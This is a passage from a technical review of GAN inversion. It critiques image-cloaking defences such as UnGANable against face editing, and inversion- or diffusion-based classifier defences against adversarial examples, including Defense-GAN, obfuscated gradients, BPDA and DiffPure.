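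Starting each inversion from the previous code instead of from scratch would also be faster, but it changes the procedure. The optimiser could stay in a local minimum that someone inverting from scratch would never reach, so the final result needs to be tested with an inversion from that person's starting point.

If the real inversion is someone else's fast encoder and it accepts queries, BPDA adds only about 0.03 seconds per step, plus any delay or fee for the queries. If the other party's inversion isn't available at all, the only options are to run a similar one in the forward pass or to use the surrogate in both passes.

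## Cloaking photographs against GAN inversion

UnGANable, which Li and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in August 2023, protects a portrait from GAN-based editing. It searches for a cloaked version of the portrait, which the owner posts instead of the original. Part of this search uses a surrogate encoder.

Li and colleagues describe UnGANable as the first defence against editing by GAN inversion. Earlier defences either detected manipulated pictures after they had spread or disrupted image translation, in which one network edits a photograph without recovering a latent code. UnGANable does not protect against image translation.

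The defense targets inversion because a manipulator with an accurate code controls every later step. A common editing method, for example, finds a flat boundary in latent space between smiling and unsmiling faces and moves the code across it. The defender can't interfere with that step but can try to make the manipulator start from the wrong code.

### The search for a cloaked image

The version called Cloak v0 is for a defender who knows the manipulator's generator and knows that the manipulator inverts by optimisation. It works like this:

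1. Train a surrogate encoder, E, on random codes and the images that the generator makes from them.
2. Invert the original photograph x with the real optimiser. The resulting code, I(x), stays fixed for the rest of the search.
3. Add a small random change δ to the photograph.
4. Run the altered photograph through E to get a code, and through a second network, F, to get features.
5. Backpropagate to the pixels and adjust δ to move the code away from I(x) and the features away from F(x). Clip any pixel change that exceeds the budget.

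The search repeats the last two steps 500 times. Its goal is to

maximise κ D(E(x + δ), I(x)) + (1 − κ) D(F(x + δ), F(x))

while keeping every pixel change below ε. D is the mean squared difference between two vectors minus their cosine similarity, so it grows when the vectors differ in size or direction. The weight κ lies between 0 and 1. At κ = 1 the search uses only the latent code, and at κ = 0 it uses only the features and the encoder has no influence.

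Both networks are ResNet-18s, standard image classifiers with 18 layers. F comes with pretrained weights and doesn't have to be the network used in the manipulator's perceptual loss. E starts from random weights and learns by minimising D between E(G(z)) and z.

Step 5 needs the gradient from the code to the pixels, which the surrogate supplies. Li and colleagues tried neither unrolling nor the implicit formula, but their choice is reasonable because an encoder is much faster than unrolling. At the speeds given earlier, computing 500 gradients takes about 45 seconds with an encoder and nearly a day with an unrolled StyleGAN inversion.

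The search therefore uses the surrogate in both passes for the altered photograph but the real optimiser for the original, which introduces an error. Suppose the code is a single number, the optimiser recovers 1.0 from the original, and the encoder predicts 1.2. The gap is 0.2 before the photograph changes. The search then pushes the encoder's output upwards, because that widens the gap fastest. If the output reaches 1.3, the gap is 0.3, but the change to the photograph accounts for only 0.1 of it. With a code of 512 numbers, the encoder's initial errors likewise influence which directions the search takes first. Measuring from E(x) instead of I(x) would remove this offset.

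The squared difference causes another problem with StyleGAN, which in its standard form rescales z to a fixed length, as progressive GANs do. The search can increase the squared difference just by lengthening the encoder's output, which doesn't change the image StyleGAN generates. The cosine part of D avoids this problem because it compares only directions, but it can rise by at most 2, while the squared difference has no upper limit.

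### Five levels of knowledge

The other four cloaks make different assumptions about what the defender knows:

| Cloak | Manipulator's method | What the defender knows | Effect on the latent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | Optimisation | Generator and inversion method | Moves the surrogate's code away from the original |
| v1 | Optimisation | Neither | None intended; changes only features |
| v2 | Hybrid | The manipulator's encoder | Pushes the encoder's output towards zero |
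| v3 | Hybrid | The encoder's answers to submitted images | Pushes the output of a copied encoder towards zero |
| v4 | Hybrid | Nothing | None intended; changes only features |

All five can use the feature network, which anyone can download. Cloak v2 doesn't need the generator, because it only has to make the encoder give the optimiser a wrong starting code.

Cloaks v1 and v4 are the same algorithm, used by a defender who knows nothing about the manipulator. Differences between their results therefore come from the manipulator's inversion method.

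### Why two cloaks aim for zero

Li and colleagues chose zero as the target for v2 and v3 after comparing nine starting points for the optimiser: an encoder's prediction, all zeros, all ones, and random codes from six distributions. They followed the loss for 200 steps from each. The encoder's prediction gave the best results, while the loss didn't fall at all when the optimiser started at zero. They concluded that a defender facing hybrid inversion should make the encoder output zero, or something close to it, so that the optimiser gets stuck.

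For v2, the objective's latent term becomes −κ D(E(x + δ), 0), where E is now the manipulator's own encoder. Cosine similarity is undefined when one vector is zero, so only the squared difference has a clear meaning here. In effect, the search shortens the encoder's output.

They observed that the optimiser fails when it starts at zero, but they didn't derive this result. Starting at zero also stalls the optimiser for G(z) = z², but only because that function is symmetric. The StyleGAN method mentioned earlier starts from all zeros and still inverts images, so the failure may depend on the generator or the software.

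A cloak with a limited budget will also rarely produce a starting code of exactly zero, and starting close to zero can have a different effect from starting at zero. For G(z) = z² with x = 1 and a step size of 0.05, an optimiser that starts at 0.001 gets within 1 per cent of the correct code, 1, in 100 steps, while one that starts at 0.00001 reaches only about 0.14. How much a small starting code hinders the manipulator therefore depends on how small it is and how long the optimiser runs.

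Because StyleGAN rescales its input codes, shortening the encoder's output without changing its direction leaves the generated image the same, so the optimiser starts with an equally good picture. But a sideways step of length 0.1 turns a typical code, with a length of about 23, by only a quarter of a degree, while it turns a code of length 0.1 by 45 degrees. A very short code could therefore lose the encoder's good starting direction within a few steps. This might explain why codes near zero invert badly, but it doesn't explain a loss that stays constant.

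In the experiments, v2 protected images much better than v3 or v4, and its lead grew with the budget. This shows that access to the manipulator's encoder helps. Li and colleagues also take it as confirmation that zero is a good target, but they didn't compare zero with other targets, such as a different person's code or any code far from the original. The advantage may therefore come from the encoder's gradient rather than from the choice of zero.

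### The copied encoder

In v3, the defender can submit images to the manipulator's encoder but can't see its weights. Li and colleagues describe training a copy of the encoder against a small generator. The generator makes images for which the copy and the real encoder give different outputs, and the copy learns to match the real encoder's output on those images. The copy should gradually become equivalent to the original, and the defender can then backpropagate through it.

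The printed algorithm instead trains the copy to recover the random code that went into the small generator, and trains the generator to make that recovery fail. The manipulator's encoder is listed as an input but isn't used in the training steps, so the copy learns nothing about it. To match the description, the algorithm would have to compare the copy's output with the real encoder's output rather than with the random code.

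To find images on which the two encoders disagree, the corrected version also requires knowing how both encoders' outputs change with the image. A defender who can only submit images can't backpropagate through the real encoder, and would have to estimate its part of the gradient with many more queries or leave it out.

If the experiments followed the description, comparing v2 with v3 is the most direct measure of how much less effective a cloak is when it relies on a surrogate. Both cloaks have the same goal, but v2 uses the real encoder's gradient and v3 uses a copy's. v3 did considerably worse. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, the comparison only shows that an encoder with no connection to the manipulator's is a poor substitute for it.

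### Tests on generated images

Li and colleagues tested the cloaks on four GANs. Two were trained on photographs of celebrities: DCGAN, which makes images of 64 by 64 pixels from codes of 100 numbers, and WGAN, which makes images of 128 by 128 pixels from codes of 128 numbers. StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, trained on portraits from Flickr, have codes of 512 numbers and made images of 256 by 256 pixels in these tests.

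For each GAN, they selected 500 generated images that the manipulator could invert successfully. These images are hard for the defender to protect, because a generator can reproduce its own images more easily than photographs. The same images suit the surrogate best, because it was trained on images from the same generator.

The simulated manipulator ran 500 optimisation steps or, in hybrid inversion, 100 steps after an encoder's prediction. Li and colleagues then used FaceNet, a face-recognition network, to check whether the reconstruction showed the same person as the original. They set the cut-off for a match by looking at pairs of original and reconstructed faces. The matching rate is the share of images that still show the same person, so a lower rate means better protection.

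For Cloak v0 on StyleGAN2, the matching rate was 0.86 at a budget of 0.01 and 0.156 at a budget of 0.1. The algorithm keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, so these budgets are about 3 and 26 on the 0 to 255 scale. With 500 images, the 0.156 rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

The cloak may not account for all of the drop to 0.86. Although the images had passed one inversion, the optimiser starts from a random code, so a second attempt can fail. Li and colleagues don't report a matching rate for a repeated inversion without a cloak, which would show how often this happens.

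### How visible the cloaks are

The largest budget gives the strongest protection but also visibly changes the picture. Li and colleagues measured image quality with two standard scores, for which higher is better. PSNR expresses the squared pixel error in decibels, and SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, with 1 for identical images. These are their results on StyleGAN2:

| Budget | PSNR, v0 | PSNR, v1 | SSIM, v0 | SSIM, v1 |
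|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 0.04 | 35.7 | 35.7 | 0.961 | 0.962 |
| 0.06 | 32.4 | 32.5 | 0.923 | 0.925 |
| 0.08 | 30.1 | 28.5 | 0.880 | 0.843 |
| 0.10 | 28.4 | 26.6 | 0.835 | 0.782 |

They regard a PSNR above 35 or an SSIM above 0.9 as good quality. The cloaks meet the PSNR standard up to a budget of 0.04 and the SSIM standard up to 0.06. They acknowledge that some changes are visible at 0.08 and 0.1, so the matching rate of 0.156 was achieved with a cloak that many owners wouldn't want on their photographs. They report no experiment in which other people looked for the changes.

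They also compared the cloaks with thirteen simple distortions, including rotation, cropping, blur, random noise and JPEG compression. All thirteen lowered the matching rate when they were strong enough, but the cloaks lowered it further at equal image quality. Noise, blur and compression were the most effective of the simple distortions. They also provide the most informative comparison, because rotation and cropping lower PSNR and SSIM sharply even if the picture looks fine, since moving a face by a few pixels changes many pixel values.

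### How much the surrogate contributes

Li and colleagues report that v0 had a lower matching rate than v1 at every budget, and attribute the difference to the latent term. The way they chose κ makes this attribution less convincing. For each generator and budget, they searched a grid of values and kept the best. The values they report are all multiples of 0.1 from 0 to 1. At κ = 0, v0 and v1 have the same objective, so v0 can do worse than v1 in such a search only by chance.

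The selection of κ also favours v0 even if the encoder contributes nothing. If all eleven values worked equally well and each matched about half of 500 images, chance alone would make the best one look up to about 3.5 percentage points better than it is. Li and colleagues mention no separate set of images for choosing κ. Choosing κ on one set and testing on another would remove this advantage.

These are the values they chose for StyleGAN2:

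| Budget | κ for v0 | κ for v2 | κ for v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.03 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.06 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.07 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Up to a budget of 0.07, the best value of κ for v0 varies with no visible pattern. If the encoder made a large and steady difference, neighbouring budgets should have similar best values. The variation suggests that κ hardly matters in this range and that the best value is determined by chance. At 0.04 the best κ is 0, so the encoder has no effect, and any difference between v0 and v1 there must come from random variation. Across all four generators, the best κ is 0 in 5 of the 40 settings for v0.

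The results at the three largest budgets are better evidence for the surrogate. At these budgets, κ is 1 for both StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, so the encoder alone did better than the features alone or any mixture of the two. It also changed the picture less. At a budget of 0.1 on StyleGAN2, the PSNR values correspond to a typical pixel change of about 10 levels out of 255 for v0 and 12 for v1. Disrupting more reconstructions with a smaller change is an improvement, but it appears only at budgets where the cloaks become visible.

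With the manipulator's real encoder, which gives a better gradient, the search for v2 dropped the features in nine of ten settings each for StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN. With a surrogate, it mostly needed a mixture until the budget was large. This fits the earlier finding that an encoder trained on generated images can have a misleading gradient for changes that take an image outside the generator's range, although the two attacks also have different targets.

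Li and colleagues don't report how far the real optimiser's code moved compared with the encoder's prediction, which would be the most useful measurement for judging the surrogate. They report only whether the reconstruction still shows the same person. A cloak can pass that test by disrupting the optimiser in some other way, even if the encoder's prediction is wrong.

### Tests on real photographs

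For real photographs, Li and colleagues tested only v1 and v4, the two cloaks without a latent term. They used StyleGAN2 and 200 portraits from Flickr. At a budget of 0.05, the matching rates were:

| Cloak | Inversion | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Optimisation | 0.474 | 0.072 |
| v4 | Hybrid | 0.606 | 0.191 |

The manipulator thus recovered the right person from about 14 of the 200 photographs by optimisation and from about 38 by hybrid inversion. These are the strongest results at a budget that a photograph's owner might accept, and neither of the cloaks behind them uses a surrogate.

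Hybrid inversion was harder to disrupt even though it ran only 100 steps. According to Li and colleagues, the cloak targets only the feature network, so it has little effect on the manipulator's encoder, which still gives the optimiser a good starting code.

The cloaks worked much better on photographs than on generated images. Li and colleagues suggest that photographs are harder to invert because the generator has never produced them, so a smaller disturbance is enough. This is plausible, but it also means that the low rates partly measure how poorly the manipulator inverts photographs even without a cloak. Suppose FaceNet accepts two faces as the same person up to a distance of 1.0, and a cloak adds 0.2 to the distance for both kinds of image. A generated face that the manipulator would otherwise reconstruct at a distance of 0.3 still passes at 0.5, while a photograph that it would reconstruct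 at 0.9 fails at 1.1.

The 200 photographs were the ones that inverted best among the 70,000 used to train StyleGAN2. This selection gives the manipulator an advantage, but it leaves untested how cloaking affects ordinary photographs, which this manipulator might fail to invert even without a cloak.

At a budget of 0.05, the photographs had an SSIM of 0.94 and a PSNR of 34.0, which corresponds to a typical change of about 5 levels out of 255. Li and colleagues call the change completely imperceptible, although the PSNR is slightly below the 35 they set as a sign of good quality.

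### A limited manipulator

All the experiments search for codes in z, because all four GANs have that space. Li and colleagues note that inversion in w works better but leave it to future work. They took their optimiser from Abdal and colleagues, whose original procedure ran 5,000 steps and could search the much larger w+ space. The simulated manipulator is therefore considerably weaker than Abdal and colleagues' method.

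A stronger manipulator, one that optimises in w+, could make the results better or worse for the defender. The optimiser can fit a cloaked photograph closely, and because the cloak is imperceptible, a close fit still shows the same person. But edits to the resulting code may turn out badly, which a test of identity before editing wouldn't detect. Cloaks against w+ would also need a different surrogate, because an encoder trained to return z can't predict the 18 separate vectors that the optimiser finds.

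Li and colleagues tested four countermeasures that a manipulator who expects cloaks might use. They tested these against v1 and v4 on real photographs, averaging over budgets from 0.01 to 0.04. Adding further noise to a cloaked image made the inversion worse. Retraining the encoder on cloaked images also made it worse, because without the originals the encoder learned to reproduce the cloaked versions. They tried retraining only against v4, as plain optimisation has no encoder. Smoothing the image and running more optimisation steps helped the manipulator slightly.

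In longer runs, matching rates rose most steeply early on and then kept rising slowly, so part of the protection measured after 500 steps in the main experiments comes from stopping the optimiser before it has finished. None of the four tests used v0, v2 or v3, so they don't show whether a cloak made with a surrogate withstands such countermeasures better or worse than one made from features alone.

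### Comparison with Fawkes

Fawkes, an earlier tool, alters photographs so that face-recognition systems trained on them learn the wrong features. Li and colleagues ran it on the same real photographs, although it does not involve GANs. It protected them less well than v1 against optimisation-based inversion, and about as well as v4 or slightly better against hybrid inversion.

Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Fawkes moves a face's features towards those of another person, who may share the same hairstyle or skin colour, while UnGANable can move them away from the original in any direction. This extra freedom could explain UnGANable's lead against optimisation-based inversion. Fawkes, however, uses larger feature networks, which could explain its slight advantage against hybrid inversion. Because the tools differ in both respects, the comparison can't separate the two explanations,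 but running both tools with the same feature network would.

They also argue that v0, v2 and v3 must be better than Fawkes, because they do better than v1 and v4. But they compared the five cloaks with one another on generated images, and compared Fawkes with v1 and v4 on photographs. The cloaks' ranking could change on photographs, where the surrogate has to handle images unlike those it was trained on.

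Fawkes works against an attack it wasn't designed for, which suggests that much of the protection comes from changing features in general. Inversion with a perceptual loss tries to match the features of the altered photograph, so a change that strongly affects one feature network may also affect another.

### Later defences and the durability of cloaks

Newer editing tools often use an encoder instead of an optimiser, so a defender who has the same encoder can backpropagate through it directly, as in v2, without a surrogate. *The Devil is in the Details* reports an encoder-based method for StyleGAN that cuts both pixel and perceptual error more than fourfold relative to StyleRes, an earlier encoder, and runs no slower than ordinary encoders. Manipulators with such a tool have less reason to wait for an optimiser.

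Shim and Yoon (2023), in *LEAT*, use this approach against several editing systems at once. Their search changes a photograph to move the output of each system's encoder as far as possible from its original value. They tested it on 500 portraits with four systems: StyleCLIP, which edits StyleGAN images according to a written description; a diffusion-based editor; a face-swapping tool; and a tool that transfers expressions from a video. Because the search doesn't depend on the edit, the defender doesn't have to guess which description a manipulator will type.

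Shim and Yoon present LEAT as the first method to attack only the encoding step. Cloak v2 with κ = 1 had already done so for a single encoder, but LEAT covers systems with very different encoders. Shim and Yoon divide each system's gradient by its length before adding the gradients together. Otherwise a gradient of length 10 would almost entirely determine the sum when added to one of length 0.1. The same step could help UnGANable, whose latent and feature terms can also differ greatly in scale. A κ of 0.5 would then give both terms equal influence at every budget, and the defender might not need to search for κ separately at each budget.

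They also found that a large change in the edited picture doesn't guarantee protection. In one example, an older defence changed more pixel values than LEAT did, but mainly in the background, and the face edit still worked. A matching rate wouldn't fully measure protection either, because an edit can fail while the person remains recognisable.

Other researchers have moved on to diffusion models. *Beauty and the Beast* (2026) protects portraits from diffusion-based face swapping and uses a StyleGAN2-based editor to make the protection less visible. After the protective change has distorted the facial features, the defender optimises a latent code in w to restore a natural-looking face.

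Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, tested a range of protective changes, including UnGANable's, and found that these don't hold up against current image models. Pleimling and colleagues also point out that a defender has only one chance to protect a photograph. Once someone has downloaded it, the owner can't replace the cloak with a better one, so a cloak made today also has to work against inversion methods that don't exist yet.

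## Classifiers that invert the image before labelling it

An adversarial example is an image with a small change that makes a classifier mislabel it. When the classifier labels a reconstruction instead of the image itself, the attacker needs a gradient through the inversion to find such a change. If that gradient is bad, the attack may fail, and the failure is easy to mistake for evidence of a strong defence.

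Work on such defences began with GANs around 2018 and has since moved to diffusion models, so the GAN results are now mainly of historical interest. But early tests of the diffusion-based defences made the same error.

### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a GAN on unaltered images and used it to process each image before classification:

1. Start from ten random codes and run 200 steps of gradient descent from each, minimising ‖G(z) − x‖².
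2. Keep the code whose reconstruction is closest to the image.
3. Give that reconstruction to the classifier.

Some classifiers defend against adversarial examples by inverting the image through a generative model and labelling the reconstruction. Ordinary images are expected to lie close to the generator's range and adversarial examples further away, so the reconstruction should keep the image's content and lose much of the malicious change.

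The Defense-GAN paper tests the defence on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, both of which contain grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. One of the attacks it uses, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss. With a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, FGSM cut one classifier's accuracy on MNIST from 99.7 per cent to 21.7 per cent. When Defense-GAN processed the images first, the same classifier scored 98.8 per cent under attack.

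The number of starts strongly affects accuracy. With 100 steps from a single start, another classifier labelled only 70.4 per cent of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 99.7 per cent for 20 starts. On altered digits, accuracy rose from 79.6 per cent after 25 steps to 93.3 per cent after 400, then fell to 90.8 per cent after 1,600. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long run reproduces some of the malicious change. Early stopping avoids this because the optimiser has hardly moved along the weak directions by then.

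### Signs of a missing gradient

Samangouei and colleagues argue that Defense-GAN resists gradient-based attacks because the attacker has to unroll all 200 steps, which takes too much computation as the number of steps grows. But computation was not the main obstacle for such small images, since one inversion took about 0.7 seconds and an unrolled gradient would take a few seconds. As Athalye and colleagues point out, the white-box attacks in the Defense-GAN paper did unroll the steps. Following the resulting gradient rarely fooled the classifier.

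The paper's own results contain a clear sign of this. Samangouei and colleagues also tested a black-box attacker, who trained a substitute classifier, starting from 150 images, and applied FGSM to the substitute. The table shows the accuracy of four classifiers behind Defense-GAN, with the same budget of 0.3 for both attackers:

| Classifier | MNIST, white-box | MNIST, black-box | Fashion-MNIST, white-box | Fashion-MNIST, black-box |
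|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.8% | 91.4% | 87.9% | 47.9% |
| B | 95.6% | 88.4% | 62.9% | 37.2% |
| C | 98.9% | 92.2% | 89.6% | 48.7% |
| D | 98.0% | 91.6% | 87.5% | 40.1% |

The black-box attacker did better in every case. The white-box attacker could have made the same changes, so the classifier's high accuracy under white-box attack reflects a poor search rather than a strong defence.

Athalye and colleagues call this problem obfuscated gradients. A defence leaves the attacker without a useful gradient, although adversarial examples still exist. They distinguish three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for instance because an operation isn't differentiable. Stochastic gradients vary with random choices the defence makes for each image. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation. Inversion with random restarts can suffer from all three.

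They also list five symptoms:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on the change don't always succeed.
- Random changes within the budget turn up adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

The table shows the second symptom. Defense-GAN also had the third, since an attack with no limit on how much it could change the image fooled even the most vulnerable classifier only 30 per cent of the time. An attacker without a limit can replace a 3 with a picture of an 8, so any rate below 100 per cent means the search failed.

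Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found obfuscated gradients in seven. They broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, only in part.

### Searching over codes instead of images

Their first attack on Defense-GAN avoids the inversion altogether. Instead of searching over images, the attacker searches over codes for one that minimises

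‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the generated image close to the original x, and ℓ is low when the classifier gives a wrong label. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. This change of variable is called reparameterisation. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so there is no loop to unroll.

An attacker can search for adversarial examples among the generator's own images, because a perfect inversion leaves those images unchanged. If G(z) is an adversarial example, its reconstruction is also G(z) and gets the same wrong label. Athalye and colleagues found such an image for every digit they tried, in less than a minute each. The average change had a Euclidean length of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for a classifier without a defence. These lengths correspond to typical pixel changes of about 19 and 13 levels out of 255. Even against a perfect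 projection onto the generator's range, the attacker would therefore need a change only about 1.5 times as large as against an undefended classifier.

This also shows that the inversion itself doesn't remove the gradient. To first order, the derivative of a perfect reconstruction with respect to the image is the projection JJ⁺ from the section on sensitivity. This projection removes only the part of the classifier's gradient that is perpendicular to the range. The search over codes follows the part that remains, which lies along the range.

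However, this attack failed against the real Defense-GAN. The optimiser doesn't recover the code exactly, so the reconstruction differs slightly from the attacker's image. Even a small error can restore the correct label, because the attack searches for the smallest change and so stops just past the point where the label changes. For example, suppose the code is a single number and the label changes at 0.50. The attacker's image might have the code 0.51, but an optimiser that can be off by 0.05 may return 0.47, which gets the correct label.

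Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA, which runs the real inversion in the forward pass and replaces it with a differentiable approximation in the backward pass. The attack succeeded on 45 per cent of the digits, leaving an accuracy of 55 per cent. The changes to each image had a length of at most 4.0, or about 36 levels per pixel.

### A stronger attack in latent space

In the example above, the attacker could aim for a code of 0.56, which gives the wrong label even if the optimiser is off by 0.05. The 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of this idea. Its attack also searches over codes, but adds random noise of a fixed length to G(z) and averages the classifier's loss over 100 noise vectors. The resulting image has to fool the classifier even when the reconstruction is slightly off.

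This attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3 per cent on the 10,000 MNIST test images, with the same limit on the change to each image and 20,000 inversion steps as in the BPDA test. With the original 200 steps and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 5 per cent. The shorter inversion gives more variable reconstructions, so Jalal and colleagues used more noise and chose the amount separately for each image.

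The attacker thus needed neither the derivative of the inversion nor a surrogate for it. But the method works only if the generator can produce an image very close to the original, which is realistic for digits. For most photographs, even the nearest generated image differs visibly from the original, so no code would keep the change imperceptible. The method wouldn't suit cloaking either, because the owner would have to post a generated picture instead of her photograph.

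The trick also requires a direct way to produce images that the defence leaves unchanged. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (Xiao and Zheng, 2019) describes a defence for which this is hard. Before classifying an image, the defence runs an attack against a second, simpler classifier and adds the resulting strong adversarial noise to the image. Xiao and Zheng's finite-difference estimates of its gradient were zero for changes below 0.00001 and erratic for larger ones, as one would expect from an optimiser that jumps between minima. BPDA with smooth stand-ins inside each step of this internal attack found adversarial examples when there were one or two steps, but hardly any when there were more than four. Xiao and Zheng present this as robustness, though by the standards of Athalye and colleagues it shows only that these particular gradients were useless to an attacker.

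### Training on pairs of codes

Jalal and colleagues also propose a remedy, which starts from a more general attack. Suppose a defence rejects every image further than η from the generator's range, and the attacker may change an image by at most ε. The original and altered images are each within η of their reconstructions, so the two reconstructions are at most 2η + ε apart. The attack searches for any two codes whose images are within this distance of each other but get different labels. Because both codes can vary freely, the attack covers every mistake the optimiser could make.

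Jalal and colleagues used these pairs to further train a classifier that was already adversarially trained on MNIST. They found 50 pairs, adjusted the classifier slightly to make its outputs agree on each pair, and then continued ordinary adversarial training for five passes through the data. They repeated this about ten times. The final classifier labels images without inverting them, so an attacker can backpropagate through it in the usual way.

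They compared it with plain adversarial training and with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, using projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps instead of one large one. These are the accuracies under a 40-step attack:

| Maximum length of the change | Adversarial training | TRADES | With pairs of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |

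All three classifiers were trained against changes of up to 1.5. The bottom right figure is surprisingly high: raising the limit from 1.5 to 2.5 lowered the new classifier's accuracy by only one percentage point, while the others lost 14 and 22. Jalal and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but it also resembles the fifth symptom of an obfuscated gradient. An attack with 100 steps gave nearly the same results, so the number of steps doesn't explain the small drop. They don't report a black-box attack or one with no limit on the size of the change, either of which would help settle the question.

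### Labelling by reconstruction error

In Defense-GAN, the classifier receives only the reconstruction. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (Alirezaei and Tasdizen, 2022) uses no separate classifier. Its generator, G(z, c), takes a class c as well as a code z. The method inverts the image once for each class and chooses the class with the lowest score. The score is the distance between the image and its reconstruction, plus a penalty for improbable codes. With ten classes, ten random starts and 200 steps per start, labelling one image takes 20,000 optimisation steps.

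Alirezaei and Tasdizen claim that this method doesn't obfuscate gradients, because the image appears directly in the score. The envelope theorem supports them if the optimiser converges. With half the squared distance in place of the distance, the score is

s_c(x) = min over z of ½‖G(z, c) − x‖² − β log P(z)

where P(z) is the probability of the code and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty doesn't contain x, so the gradient is the image minus its reconstruction for that class. Now let a be the correct class and b a wrong one, with reconstructions G_a and G_b. The attacker wants to raise s_a − s_b, and its gradient is

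(x − G_a) − (x − G_b) = G_b − G_a

The best small change therefore adds whatever is in the wrong reconstruction but not in the correct one. For example, to make a 3 look like an 8, the attacker darkens the gaps on the left of the 3. Finding this change requires no unrolling, Hessian or surrogate. If the score uses the distance itself, as theirs does, each bracket on the left must be divided by its length.

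Their own formula has an additional term for how the reconstruction changes with the image. When the inversion reaches a minimum, this term and the change in the penalty cancel out. With only 200 steps, the cancellation is approximate, and random starts can make the score vary between runs, so the gradient is usable but not exact.

The method also guarantees some robustness to small changes in the image, though its inventors don't mention this. Moving the image by a length r changes its distance from any fixed image by at most r. If the inversion is perfect, the score for every class therefore also changes by at most r. When the lowest score is 2 and the next lowest is 6, no change shorter than 2 can alter the label. A real optimiser may miss the best code for the second class, though, and the true gap is then smaller than the measured one.

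The test results mostly fit a usable gradient. The budget for all attacks was 0.3 per pixel, and the black-box figures are for the more damaging of two substitutes:

| Test | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.50% | 84.48% |
| Black-box, one step | 95.63% | 72.13% |
| White-box, one step | 86.38% | 41.80% |
| White-box, many steps (PGD) | 85.77% | 36.92% |

White-box attacks did more damage than black-box ones, and many steps did more damage than one. But on MNIST, PGD lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point more than a single step did, which is little for such a large budget, so a better attack may exist. For Defense-GAN, by contrast, Alirezaei and Tasdizen quote accuracies on Fashion-MNIST of 81.4 per cent under the one-step attack and 85.2 per cent under PGD. The one-step attack did more damage, which is a symptom of obfuscated gradients.

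Adversarial training did better under the same PGD attack, with 92.0 per cent on MNIST and 71.7 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. Alirezaei and Tasdizen also say that their method significantly outperforms Defense-GAN under BPDA, but the 55 per cent they quote for MNIST is not directly comparable, because it comes from Athalye and colleagues, who limited the overall length of the change to the image rather than the change to each pixel. A usable gradient makes the accuracy figures more trustworthy, but it doesn't make the classifier robust, and on Fashion-MNIST the attacker still changed more than half of the originally correct labels.

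### Purification with diffusion models

Newer defences clean images with a diffusion model, which is called purification. They add enough random noise to cover up a small malicious change, then remove the noise step by step. Purification doesn't search for a latent code, and every denoising step is differentiable, so an exact gradient exists. Computing it is difficult because it requires storing the intermediate values of a long chain of steps.

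DiffPure, an influential purifier from 2022, avoided the storage with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation and computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. This gradient is approximate, and *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) points out that it depends on the numerical solver. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites DiffPure's original claim of 70.64 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

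Later tests with exact gradients gave much lower figures. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used checkpointing and reports 55.96 per cent accuracy for DiffPure. For GDMP, another purifier, accuracy fell from the claimed 90.10 per cent to 40.97 per cent. The new tests also replaced AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with PGD, so the gradient may not account for the whole drop. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports a 22.78 per cent loss for earlier purifiers that steer the denoising with a guidance signal, once the attacker used the full gradient. The original tests of these purifiers had left out the effect of an attack on that signal.

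Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, also used checkpointing, saving the random noise of each step along with the intermediate image. They compared their attack with *DiffAttack* (2023), which backpropagates through the chain in segments and adds a loss that pushes the intermediate images off course. The budget was 8 on the 0 to 255 scale:

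| Purifier | Attack | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, average of 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion (as in DiffPure) | Du and colleagues | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| Continuous diffusion (as in DiffPure) | DiffAttack | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| Discrete diffusion | Du and colleagues | 40.20% | 35.29% |
| Discrete diffusion | DiffAttack | 64.70% | 67.65% |
| Energy-based model | Du and colleagues | 7.84% | 6.08% |

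The energy-based purifier follows the gradient of a learned function, with added noise, instead of running a diffusion model. It offered almost no protection.

Purification is random, so the same image can get different labels on different runs. Averaging the classifier's outputs over 50 runs made DiffAttack look weaker and the attack of Du and colleagues look stronger. Presumably, some of DiffAttack's images had fooled the classifier only by chance in a single run, while those of Du and colleagues fooled it more consistently.

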